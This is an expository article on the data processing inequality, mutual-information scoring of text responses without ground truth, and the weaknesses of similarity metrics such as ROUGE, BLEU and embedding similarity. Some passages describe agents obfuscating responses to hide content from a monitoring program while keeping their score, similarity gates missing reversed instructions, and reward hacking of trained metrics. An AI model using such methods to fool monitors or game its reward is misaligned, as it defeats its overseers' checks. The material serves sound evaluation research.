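# The data processing inequality and the resistance of mutual-information scores to manipulated responses

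## Scoring a response by comparing it with another

The data processing inequality is a theorem of information theory that someone with only a message to work from cannot rewrite it to carry more information about anything else. Economists and computer scientists have used the theorem to design scores for reports that nobody can check against a right answer. Such a score measures how much information one report shares with a second report on the same thing, and merely rewording the first report cannot increase that amount. Scores based on word overlap or a language model's judgment have no comparable guarantee.

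*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) prints extracts from two peer reviews of one submission to the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations, one written by a human and the other by GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The human leans towards rejection because people already know how to learn symmetric functions (the review cites a textbook exercise) and because the reviewer doubts that the paper's idea would carry over to problems where prior knowledge is less precise. GPT-4's review praises the theory, calls the single hidden layer both a strength and a weakness, and recommends more complex architectures and broader experiments. It reads well, but much of it would fit many other submissions. An editor who suspects this cannot prove it, because reviews are judgements and have no answer key. Hiring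 a third person to grade the reviews doesn't solve the problem, as Lu and colleagues point out, because somebody must then motivate the grader. But the editor does have a second review of the same paper to compare with the first.

The *source* is the document, question or item to which the responses refer, here the submitted paper. The *candidate*, written $X$, is the response that receives the score. The *reference*, written $Y$, is another response to the same source. It may come from an ordinary peer, and it may be wrong. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) uses this set-up to rank language models and assumes that candidate and reference are independent once the source is fixed. In the example, the two reviewers did not confer, so their reviews are related only through the paper. $X$ and $Y$ are random variables whose values vary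 as we imagine repeatedly drawing a paper and then a review of it from each reviewer. The information they share is a property of that whole process, and a single pair of texts is only one sample of it.

There are three kinds of score for a candidate. A *similarity metric* measures how alike the two texts are. ROUGE and BLEU count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. An *LLM judge* is a language model that rates the candidate or chooses the better of two responses. A mutual-information score estimates how much better the reference can be predicted with the candidate than without it. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) describes moving from a judge to a mutual-information score as changing the evaluating model's task from deciding which output is better to deciding whether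 two outputs share information about the same source, and the same model can do both tasks.

Shared information is not quite the same as quality. Two reviewers who both paraphrase the abstract share a lot of information, and a reviewer who spots a fatal error gets no credit for it if the reference review missed it. Robertson and Koyejo therefore treat their score as a signal that a response has preserved information, and claim agreement with quality only for the domains where they tested it.

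### Two reasons to alter a response

An agent that knows the scoring rule may alter its response to get a higher score. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) call a change a *manipulation* if it is intended to raise the score without adding content about the source. Their examples include polishing the style and appending the same empty sentences to every response. They distinguish this from *degradation*, which removes or corrupts content, as when a lazy reviewer writes a review from the abstract alone. A good score should fall after a degradation, but after a manipulation it only has to avoid rising, because the manipulated response may still contain everything in the original.

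The other aim is to keep a reader, or a monitoring program, from noticing what a response contains. An agent with this aim may care little about the score. *Obfuscation* is rewriting that makes content harder to recognise, whether or not any content is lost. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) discusses a strategy in which a rater reports "good" whenever her impression is bad, and "bad" whenever it is good. A reader who takes her reports literally will misread every one. But anyone who knows about the swap can undo it, so no information is lost, and her reports share exactly as much information with a peer's as honest ones would.

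The data processing inequality bears on the first aim because it limits how high an agent can score by rewriting its response. It sets no lower limit, so an agent willing to accept a low score can still garble its response. If an agent encodes its response without loss, the information shared with the other response remains intact, but a practical estimator may no longer detect it.

### Measuring shared information

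*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A product is good or poor with equal probability. Two raters try it separately, and each forms a favourable impression with probability 0.85 if the product is good and 0.45 if it is poor. The product is the source, one rating is the candidate and the other is the reference. Everything in the table below can be calculated from these numbers.

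| Candidate | Reference | Probability, same product | Probability, if ratings were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| favourable | favourable | 0.4625 | 0.4225 |
| favourable | unfavourable | 0.1875 | 0.2275 |
| unfavourable | favourable | 0.1875 | 0.2275 |
| unfavourable | unfavourable | 0.1625 | 0.1225 |

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a random variable is before anyone observes it:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y).$$

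Entropy is the average surprise at the outcome, where less likely outcomes count as more surprising. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. In the example, a rating is favourable with probability 0.65, so its entropy is about 0.934 bits.

*Mutual information* is the part of that uncertainty which the other variable removes:

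$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Here $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. The sum on the right expresses the mutual information as a comparison between the two columns of probabilities in the table. The first column shows how often each pair of responses occurs together, and the second shows how often it would occur if the responses were independent. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the first distribution from the second, and it is zero exactly when the columns are identical. In the example it is about 0.022 bits, so hearing one rater lowers the uncertainty about the other from 0.934 to 0.912 bits. This reduction is very small, as one would expect from a noisy one-word verdict.

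The fraction inside the logarithm is the *density ratio*. It is 1.09 for two favourable ratings and 1.33 for two unfavourable ones. Agreement on the rarer verdict is better evidence of a common source, and mutual information gives it more weight. A plain count of matches would give both kinds of agreement equal weight.

Kullback–Leibler divergence is only one way of measuring the gap between the columns. Take any convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, and define the *f-mutual information* as

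$$I_f(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right).$$

In words: apply $f$ to each density ratio and average the results as though the responses were independent. A ratio of 1 contributes nothing, and $f$ fixes the price of departures from 1. The choice $f(t)=t\log t$ gives back ordinary mutual information. The choice $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$ gives *total-variation mutual information*,

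$$I_{TV}(X;Y) = \tfrac12\sum_{x,y}\bigl|p(x,y)-p(x)\,p(y)\bigr|,$$

which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the columns and always lies between 0 and 1. (Kong and Schoenebeck leave out the factor of one half, so their values are twice as large.) Each row of the table differs by 0.04, so here it equals 0.08.

Total-variation mutual information also measures how well someone can tell whether two ratings concern the same product or two unrelated ones. The best rule in this example is to answer "same" when the ratings agree. Ratings of one product agree 62.5 per cent of the time and ratings of unrelated products 54.5 per cent, so the difference is again 0.08. In general, total-variation mutual information is the largest gap that any such rule can achieve between its rate of "same" answers on true pairs and its rate on mismatched ones. A rule of this kind is called a *critic*,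 and a language model can serve as one.

It remains to say what counts as merely rewriting a response. Let $X'$ be the altered candidate. The three variables form a *Markov chain*, written $Y - X - X'$, if

$$p(x'\mid x,y) = p(x'\mid x).$$

This means that once the original response $X$ is known, the reference $Y$ doesn't help predict the altered response $X'$. Any such change is called *post-processing*. Paraphrasing, translating, cutting, padding and replacing words at random all qualify, provided the rewriter doesn't consult the source or the reference again. A reviewer who rereads the paper before revising is therefore not post-processing. The data processing inequality guarantees that $I_f(X';Y)\le I_f(X;Y)$ under post-processing, for any choice of $f$.

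If a rater stops reporting honestly and always answers "favourable", her agreement with the reference rises from 62.5 to 65 per cent, so a score that counts matches would reward the change. But her mutual information with the reference drops to zero, because a constant answer doesn't help predict anything.

### From peer prediction to text

The subject began with the problem of the rater who always says "favourable". Miller and colleagues (2005) observed that a rater with a bad experience should still expect the next rater to be satisfied (with probability 0.54 in their example), so paying her for agreement would encourage her to hide it. Their *peer-prediction method* converts her report into a forecast of what a "reference rater" will say, then pays her the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the reference rater's actual report. After a bad experience, an honest report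 earns −0.69 on average and a false "favourable" earns −0.75 (adding a constant to every payment can make them positive). She therefore earns most by being honest if the others are honest. However, whoever computes the forecast must know in advance how raters' impressions are correlated. Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) removes this requirement by asking respondents to predict one another's answers as well as give their own, and rewarding answers that turn out more common than the predictions implied, though the original proof needs an infinite number of respondents. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) considered raters who each answer several similar yes-or-no questions (a small number is enough), and paid them for agreement on the same question minus agreement across different ones.

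Kong and Schoenebeck (2019) recognised all three schemes as payments for shared information. The expected payment in Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, for instance, is the total-variation mutual information when both raters are honest, 0.08 in the example above. Kong and Schoenebeck proposed paying each agent the mutual information between her report and a peer's. Misreporting only processes what she privately knows, which cannot increase the mutual information, so honesty maximises her expected payment whatever the others do. They conceded an element of "wishful thinking", because a payer sees reports but not the probabilities behind them. Their remedy was to count how often each pair of answers occurs, which in theory requires infinitely many similar questions. Counting does not work for free text, because almost no review occurs twice. In 2024, Lu and colleagues instead used a language model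 to estimate the probability of one review given another. Later that year, Xu and colleagues turned the payment into a score for benchmarking models. Robertson and Koyejo did without such probabilities and prompted a model to act as the critic, while *PromptNCE* (2026) returns to probabilities but obtains them by prompting. All these methods use a language model's estimate in place of the true distribution, but the inequality is about the true distribution.

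## Why processing a response cannot add information

Suppose one person holds a response $X$ and another holds only $X'$, a rewritten version that somebody made from $X$ without a further look at the source or the reference. The first person can always put herself in the second person's position by carrying out the rewrite herself, tossing coins if the rewrite is random. So she can predict the reference $Y$ at least as well as the second person can. The data processing inequality expresses this as a relation between two quantities. If $Y - X - X'$ is a Markov chain, then

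$$I(X';Y)\le I(X;Y),$$

and the same holds with $I_f$ in place of $I$ for every convex $f$.

For example, let $X$ and $Y$ be the verdicts of two reviewers, where 1 means accept and 0 means reject. Each reviewer accepts half of all papers, and they agree on 90 per cent of them. Each matching pair, (1, 1) or (0, 0), then has probability 0.45, compared with 0.25 under independence, so its density ratio is 0.45/0.25 = 1.8. Each mismatched pair has probability 0.05, so its ratio is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. The table shows the effects of four ways of reporting $X$.

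| Report | Agreement with $Y$ | Ratio if they agree | Ratio if they differ | Mutual information (bits) | Total-variation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ itself | 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.531 | 0.40 |
| $X$, flipped at random 10% of the time | 82% | 1.64 | 0.36 | 0.320 | 0.32 |
| $X$, always flipped | 10% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.531 | 0.40 |
| always 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 82 per cent in the second row is the chance that the verdicts matched and the report was not flipped (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), plus the chance that the verdicts differed and flipping the report made it match (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

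### The proof for Shannon information

The proof needs one more quantity, the *conditional mutual information* $I(X;Y\mid X')$. This is the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ within each group of cases that share a value of $X'$, averaged over the groups. It measures how much $X$ still helps to predict $Y$ once $X'$ is known. It cannot be negative, because mutual information is never negative within any group.

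The *chain rule* splits the information that two variables jointly carry about a third. It follows from the definition of mutual information as a reduction in entropy, by subtracting and adding the same term:

$$I(X,X';Y)=\bigl[H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)\bigr]+\bigl[H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,X')\bigr].$$

The first bracket is $I(X;Y)$ and the second is $I(X';Y\mid X)$. Since the order of the two variables makes no difference to the total, there are two ways to write it:

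$$I(X,X';Y)=I(X;Y)+I(X';Y\mid X)=I(X';Y)+I(X;Y\mid X').$$

Now the Markov condition comes in. Once $X$ is known, $X'$ is of no further help in predicting $Y$, so $I(X';Y\mid X)=0$ and

$$I(X;Y)=I(X';Y)+I(X;Y\mid X').$$

The last term is at least zero, which proves the inequality. The equation also gives the exact loss. When the agent flips her verdict 10 per cent of the time, the loss is 0.531 − 0.320 = 0.211 bits, which is the average information that someone who had seen only the noisy copy would gain from seeing the original.

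### The proof for every f-divergence

Most $f$-mutual informations have no chain rule of this kind, so total variation needs a different argument. It starts from the density ratio, which one can write as $r(x,y)=p(y\mid x)/p(y)$. Let $r'(x',y)$ be the corresponding ratio for the altered response. To predict $Y$ from $x'$, one considers each original response that might lie behind $x'$ and weights its prediction by its probability. This gives

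$$r'(x',y)=\frac{p(y\mid x')}{p(y)}=\sum_x p(x\mid x')\,r(x,y).$$

The Markov condition justifies using $p(y\mid x)$ for each original response, whatever the value of $x'$, so every new ratio is a weighted average of old ones. With the 10 per cent flip, a reported 1 was originally a 1 with probability 0.9, and the new ratio for a matching pair is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.64, as in the table. Averaging moves the ratios towards 1, their value under independence.

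A convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function's values. Mathematicians call this fact Jensen's inequality, and here it gives

$$f\bigl(r'(x',y)\bigr)\le\sum_x p(x\mid x')\,f\bigl(r(x,y)\bigr).$$

The last step is to multiply both sides by $p(x')\,p(y)$ and sum over all $x'$ and $y$. The left side becomes $I_f(X';Y)$. On the right, $p(x')\,p(x\mid x')$ summed over $x'$ is $p(x)$, so the right side becomes $\sum_{x,y}p(x)\,p(y)\,f(r(x,y))$, which is $I_f(X;Y)$. Kong and Schoenebeck write their proof with matrices, but it also relies on a single use of convexity.

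### When nothing is lost

For Shannon information, the two sides are equal exactly when $I(X;Y\mid X')=0$, which means that once you have $X'$, also seeing $X$ doesn't help you predict $Y$. Statisticians call such an $X'$ a *sufficient statistic*.

A reversible rewrite always meets this condition, because a reader who knows the rule can recover $X$ from $X'$. Examples include flipping every verdict, appending the same empty paragraph to every review, and replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet. Some irreversible rewrites also meet the condition. For example, if a reviewer's choice between "wrong" and "incorrect" doesn't help predict the other review, an editor can change every "incorrect" to "wrong" without reducing the shared information.

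The proof by convexity gives the same condition for every *strictly* convex $f$, meaning one whose graph has no straight segments. Jensen's inequality is then an equality only if all the ratios in the average are equal. A rewrite can therefore merge two responses without losing information only if both lead to the same prediction of $Y$.

Total variation is less sensitive to averaging. The graph of $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$ consists of two straight lines that meet at 1, so averaging reduces the value only when it mixes ratios above 1 with ratios below 1. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020) has an example that shows the difference. Two reviewers grade papers as reject, neutral or accept. Half of the papers are good, and these receive the three grades with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Bad papers receive them with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.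 The density ratios are as follows.

| | Peer: reject | Peer: neutral | Peer: accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reject** | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| **Neutral** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Accept** | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

Suppose the first reviewer now reports "accept" whenever her honest grade is neutral. Nobody can then tell her neutral reviews from her positive ones, and the Shannon information falls from 0.029 to 0.024 bits. But the total-variation value stays at 0.08. The ratios for a neutral grade are exactly 1 and so lie at the bend, which means that averaging them with the ratios for "accept" does not lower the value.

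The same leniency affects the *correlated agreement mechanism*, a payment rule for questions with more than two possible answers that Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues introduced in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016). It rewards pairs of answers that occur together more often than chance would predict, and with honest agents its expected payment is a total-variation mutual information. Shnayder and colleagues claim only that it is *informed truthful*, meaning that no strategy pays more than honesty and that honesty pays strictly more than reports that ignore the source, but other strategies may tie with honesty. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives a condition that excludes such ties when the peer is honest. It requires that no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlation with the peer's answers, and that none of these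 correlations is exactly zero. The neutral grade fails this condition because it is uncorrelated with every grade the peer can give, so merging it with another grade does not lower the expected payment.

### From the inequality to an incentive

Kong and Schoenebeck proposed paying an agent the $f$-mutual information between her report and a peer's. Under this payment, an agent with response $X$ cannot earn more by reporting some $X'$ that she makes from $X$.

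The peer may not be honest either. Let him report $Y'$, which he makes from his own response $Y$. As long as the two agents make their changes separately, with no shared coin tosses, $Y' - X - X'$ is still a Markov chain, and the inequality applies with $Y'$ in place of $Y$:

$$I_f(X';Y')\le I_f(X;Y').$$

The agent therefore needn't guess what her peer is doing. If he flips 10 per cent of his verdicts in the fair-bit example, she scores 0.320 bits by reporting honestly, but only 0.198 if she also flips 10 per cent of hers. If he flips all of his, she still scores 0.531 by reporting honestly. If he always reports 1, she scores zero whatever she does. Economists call a strategy *dominant* if it is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other player does.

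Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment is the rate at which two reviewers agree on the same question minus the rate at which they agree across different questions. With honest reviewers it averages 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which equals the total-variation mutual information. Against a peer who flips every verdict, an honest reviewer agrees on only 10 per cent of papers and earns 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. She would earn more by flipping hers too, so honesty is not a dominant strategy under this rule, though it is an equilibrium because it is best when the peer is honest. Total-variation mutual information takes the absolute value of each departure from independence, so a payment equal to it would be 0.4 whether the peer is honest or flips every verdict.

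Because $f$-mutual information is symmetric in its two variables, the inequality also holds when the peer processes his response: $I_f(X;Y')\le I_f(X;Y)$. His garbling can lower the agent's payment but can't raise it, so both agents earn the most when both are honest. This result depends on the symmetry. Kong and Schoenebeck construct another family of measures, *Bregman mutual information*, based on how much $X$ improves a forecast of $Y$ under any scoring rule that rewards accurate forecasts. Processing $X$ can't raise these measures either, so honesty remains dominant, but processing $Y$ may raise them.

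The discussion so far has assumed that forming a response takes no effort. Suppose a reviewer reads half of the papers and tosses a coin for the rest. Her reports are distributed just as if she had read everything and then replaced half of her verdicts at random, so the inequality applies to her too. Kong and Schoenebeck prove the stronger result that she earns at most half of the full payment, because $f$-mutual information is convex in the agent's strategy. In the fair-bit example she agrees with her peer 70 per cent of the time. Her total-variation payment is 0.20, half of the full amount, and her Shannon payment is 0.119 bits, well under half. Her best choice is therefore to read every paper or none, depending on whether the full payment outweighs the effort of reading.

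Varying the rewrite from one source to the next does not help either. If the sources are a priori similar and arrive in random order, using different rules for different sources amounts to using one randomised rule for all of them, as Kong and Schoenebeck observe, following Dasgupta and Ghosh. An agent who can tell the sources apart by some other means has extra information, so the theorem does not apply to her.

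### Reports that tie with honesty

The inequality guarantees only that no altered report scores higher than an honest one, which is all that Robertson and Koyejo's definition of resistance to gaming requires. An altered report can still tie with an honest one, even when $f$ is strictly convex. Shannon information comes from $f(t)=t\log t$, which is strictly convex, yet in the fair-bits example a reviewer who flips every verdict scores 0.531 bits, the same as an honest reviewer. Strict convexity lowers the score when processing averages unequal ratios, but relabelling only moves the ratios to different cells of the table.

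A weaker claim holds if the peer is honest and no two of the agent's possible responses lead to the same prediction of his response. By the equality condition, any rewrite that merges two responses, even occasionally, then loses information under a strictly convex $f$, so the best reports are all reversible versions of the honest one. Schoenebeck and Yu call this condition on responses *stochastic relevance*. Every payment rule needs it to make honesty strictly best, because an agent whose two possible responses give her the same expectations about her peer has no reason to prefer reporting one over the other. Even the weaker claim doesn't apply to the total-variation score that Robertson and Koyejo recommend, since total variation is not strictly convex. Under that score, the reviewer who reports her neutral grades as "accept" does as well as she would by reporting honestly, although her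 rewrite is irreversible.

Kong and Schoenebeck call relabellings *permutation strategies* and exclude them from every claim that honesty is strictly better. For the remaining strategies, their proof requires a *fine-grained* distribution, in which no two pairs of responses have the same density ratio. This condition is stronger than necessary. It never holds for two interchangeable reviewers, because (accept, reject) and (reject, accept) have the same ratio. The three-grade example fails the condition for this reason, but it satisfies stochastic relevance.

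They also prove that a cleverer payment rule would not break the tie, at least if the payer doesn't know in advance how impressions are distributed. Suppose raters in one world have favourable impressions of 65 per cent of products, and a second world is identical except that "favourable" and "unfavourable" are exchanged. If all raters in either world swap their reports, the payer receives exactly what honest raters in the other world would send, and must pay the same. Now suppose that honesty paid strictly more than swapping in both worlds. Honest raters in the first world would earn more than swappers there, and therefore more than honest raters in the second. By the same reasoning, honest raters in the second world would earn more than honest raters in the first, which is a contradiction.

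A payer who knows the distribution can sometimes tell honest reports from relabelled ones, as in the peer-prediction method of Miller and colleagues. Suppose the payer in the fair-bit example knows that honest reviewers agree 90 per cent of the time, and pays the logarithm of the honest density ratio for each pair of reports. A reviewer who flips every report then averages about −2.0 bits when paired with an honest peer, instead of 0.531. Honesty and flipping tie when the payer has to infer what the reports mean from the reports themselves.

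Although relabelling earns the same score as truthful reporting, Kong and Schoenebeck consider it unnatural and risky, and point out that it saves no effort. Shnayder and colleagues add that it requires coordination and brings no benefit. The coordination argument holds for payments based on agreement, where an agent who relabels alone loses money, but not for mutual information, where she can relabel alone and earn the same amount. The lack of benefit is probably enough to reassure us about a rater who cares only about her pay. But an agent with another reason to hide what it has seen can relabel its reports without losing any of its score.

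### An average over many sources

The inequality applies to an average over many sources, so an agent can still raise the score of a single response to one source by altering that response.

The natural score for a single pair of texts is the logarithm of its density ratio, called the *pointwise mutual information*. The average of this score over all pairs is the mutual information. For the fair bits, the score is $\log_2 1.8 = 0.85$ when the verdicts agree and $\log_2 0.2 = -2.32$ when they differ. The next table shows what happens to individual papers when the agent flips 10 per cent of her verdicts at random and the scorer uses the correct ratios for the altered reports (1.64 and 0.36).

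| Original verdicts | Flipped? | Share of papers | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agree | no | 81% | 0.85 | 0.71 | −0.13 |
| agree | yes | 9% | 0.85 | −1.47 | −2.32 |
| differ | no | 9% | −2.32 | −1.47 | +0.85 |
| differ | yes | 1% | −2.32 | 0.71 | +3.04 |
| **All papers** | | 100% | 0.53 | 0.32 | −0.21 |

The score rises on one paper in ten. In a few of these cases, the flip happens to turn a disagreement into an agreement. More often, the disagreement remains but the penalty shrinks, because a mismatch with a less reliable reviewer is less surprising.

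The agent can't exploit this, because she would need to know which papers the peer judged differently, and she sees only her own verdict. With the pointwise score, an agent who has seen her own response $x$, but not the reference, cannot expect to gain by changing it. This holds for each $x$ separately, averaging only over the references that might accompany it. The score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual reference, plus a term she cannot influence. That logarithm is highest on average when the forecast matches the true probabilities given $x$, so a forecast based on an altered response does no better.

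A higher score for one rewritten review is therefore no evidence against the theorem, and a lower score is hardly evidence for it. Xu and colleagues accordingly state their requirement in terms of the expected score. Even in the fair-bit example, where all the probabilities are known exactly, the change in score has a mean of −0.21 bits and a standard deviation of 0.78 bits, so an experiment needs about 55 papers for the average fall to be twice its standard error.

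## How surface changes fool similarity metrics

The data processing inequality does not apply to similarity metrics. An agent can make a response look more like the reference while conveying less, or make it look quite different without changing what it conveys.

### Four measures of likeness

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 to evaluate summaries, counts the words that two texts have in common. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, ignores the order of the words. If the candidate has $|x|$ words, the reference has $|y|$ and they share $m$, then the precision is $m/|x|$ and the recall is $m/|y|$. The usual score is their harmonic mean, called F1:

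$$\text{ROUGE-1}=\frac{2m}{|x|+|y|}.$$

Suppose the reference is "the drug lowered blood pressure in 40 of 50 patients" and the candidate is "the drug lowered blood pressure in most patients". The reference has ten words and the candidate has eight. Every word of the candidate except "most" also occurs in the reference, so $m=7$ and the score is 14/18, or 0.78. ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps.

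BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues published in 2002 for machine translation, uses only precision. For each length $n$ from one to four, let $p_n$ be the share of the candidate's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. Then

$$\text{BLEU}=b\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4},$$

where $b$ is a penalty of $e^{1-|y|/|x|}$ if the candidate is shorter than the reference, and 1 otherwise. In the example the four precisions are 7/8, 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5. The fourth root of their product is 0.71, and the penalty for brevity reduces it to 0.55.

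The table compares this candidate with three others, using the same reference.

| Candidate | Consistent with the reference? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the drug lowered blood pressure in most patients | yes | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| the medicine reduced hypertension in most participants | yes | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| the drug lowered blood pressure in no patients | no | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
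| the drug lowered blood pressure in 4 of 50 patients | no | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

The second candidate paraphrases the first, but it shares only "the" and "in" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score drops to 0.24. The third contradicts the reference but scores the same as the first, because "no" counts as one more word that doesn't match. The last candidate copies the reference except for one digit, and scores higher than either true sentence.

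BERTScore, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, gives partial credit for related words. The embedding of each word (or piece of a word) is a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. The likeness of two vectors is their cosine,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For every word in the candidate, BERTScore finds the most similar word in the reference, and the average of these cosines is the precision. Starting from the words of the reference gives the recall, and F1 combines the two as before. The remaining metric, *embedding similarity*, does without the matching of words. An embedding model turns each text into a single vector, and the score is the cosine of the two vectors.

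Both methods should raise the paraphrase's score, since "medicine" and "drug" have similar vectors. But models learn these vectors from the contexts words appear in, and "most" and "no" appear in much the same contexts, as do 40 and 4, so the false sentences may score higher too.

### Small edits that change the meaning

A single false word lowers a word-overlap score less in a longer text. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) print a 76-word answer about American Independence Day, followed by four versions with more and more errors. The first changes only the date of the Declaration of Independence, from July 4 to August 5, and its ROUGE-1 score against the original works out at 0.97. The last version calls the holiday an unofficial event, moves it to 1781 and has the colonies leave Spanish rule, but still scores 0.82. The paper also describes a 2021 study,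 GO FIGURE, which planted errors in reference summaries and found that ROUGE sometimes gave the more corrupted summary the higher score.

Embedding similarity has the same problem. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) takes a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" and changes the phrase to "may very well be available". The cosine similarity between the two sentences is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

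In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a deployed program that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and flags it if the cosine similarity of their embeddings falls below 0.60. The program flagged none of 56 changes that broke the meaning. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and still scored 0.96. A stricter threshold would hardly have helped, because the lowest score among the harmful changes was 0.83 and harmless rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99. Weakening "must" to "should" and altering a quantity were even harder to detect than negation.

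Similarity metrics can score a reversed instruction as closer to the original than a faithful restatement, because people change only a word or two to reverse an instruction but replace nearly all the words to restate it in fresh ones. In the texts Frias used, a reversal shared about 72 per cent of its vocabulary with the original, and a full restatement shared only 6 per cent. Across nine configurations of embedding models and 20 original sentences, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did in all 180 comparisons.

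Good embeddings do register a reversal of meaning, but in ordinary text the difference in wording outweighs it. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best configurations ranked the paraphrase above the reversal 79 to 90 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The model in the deployed program performed close to chance. The samples are small (ten pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap) and the work has a single author, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), negating a sentence confused embedding models in 29 per cent of cases, which also suggests that they are only partly blind to meaning.

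Numbers may be harder still. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differ only in the number, here 20% and 5%. They checked which answer had the higher cosine similarity to the question. Across 13 embedding models and a range of number formats, it was the right answer 54 per cent of the time. This test somewhat overstates the problem for scoring one response against another, because it requires a model to compare a number with a threshold, not just recognise that 40 and 4 are different. But the result suggests that cosine similarity reflects a sentence's topic much better than its figures.

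The largest recent test, *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), covers machine translation. It used 705 English passages with translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and damaged the human reference translation in seven ways while leaving the translation under evaluation unchanged. For metrics that simply compare two texts, it makes little difference which one is damaged. Typing errors in about 30 per cent of the reference lowered BERTScore by 0.068 on average. Adding or removing a negation, which reverses the claim and which readers would surely find harder to forgive, lowered it by 0.011. The metric chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters and runs from 0 to 100, showed the same pattern, falling by 13 points for the typing errors and by 5 for the reversed claim.

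Kim and colleagues' most striking result needs more caution. When they swapped the names in the reference for others, BERTScore rose in 95 per cent of cases and chrF in 98 per cent, by an average of 43 points. A wrong name should make the reference less like a correct translation, so the swap alone can't account for such a rise. The rise was also largest where they swapped the fewest names. GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, produced the altered references and may have changed other wording in ways that brought them closer to the machine translations. It wrote the negated references as well, so the small penalty for negation could also be partly an artefact. Human judges who saw the damaged and undamaged texts side by side preferred the undamaged one in 99.8 per cent of cases and called the rest ties.

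Mistakes in the reference also carry over into a similarity metric's scores. Kim and colleagues scored 288 German translations in which annotators had found no errors against a second human translation. The correlation between chrF and human ratings was weakly positive (0.14) when the second translation was also free of errors, but negative (−0.16) when it had errors.

### Metrics trained on human ratings

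Later metrics are trained to predict human ratings, which ought to make them less sensitive to wording. In tests by Kim and colleagues, two such metrics for translation, XCOMET and MetricX, handled the swapped names much better than BERTScore, though each still gave a higher score with the altered reference about a quarter of the time. They also scored a translation higher against a reference in the wrong language in 12 to 14 per cent of cases, which chrF never did.

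Other studies find both kinds of failure in learned metrics. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) rewrote summaries without changing their meaning. On legal texts, paraphrasing and restating a claim as an equivalent negation each sharply lowered AlignScore, a learned measure of whether a summary is faithful to its source. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) examined translations of social media posts and found that 29 per cent of its validation samples had a high XCOMET score and a low human rating. Cultural misunderstandings were especially common among these. CometKiwi, a related metric that compares the translation with the original post instead of a reference, gave translations with severe errors a higher average score (0.569) than error-free ones (0.532). The study attributes this to literal translations, which follow the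 post's wording but miss its meaning.

These weaknesses become more serious when a system trains on the score, because training reinforces whatever raises it. In 2017 Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a summariser directly on ROUGE. It scored higher on ROUGE than their other versions, but human readers found its summaries less readable. Researchers now call this *reward hacking*, which *RIVAL* (2025) describes as exploiting flaws in a reward instead of doing the task. Reward hacking still occurs with better metrics. *Mending the Holes* (2026) reports that translation models trained by reinforcement learning exploit a variety of failures in MetricX.

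### Agreement that carries no information

Better embeddings might one day separate 40 from 4 and "most" from "no", but they would not stop the rater who always answers "favourable", because any metric can already compare single-word answers perfectly.

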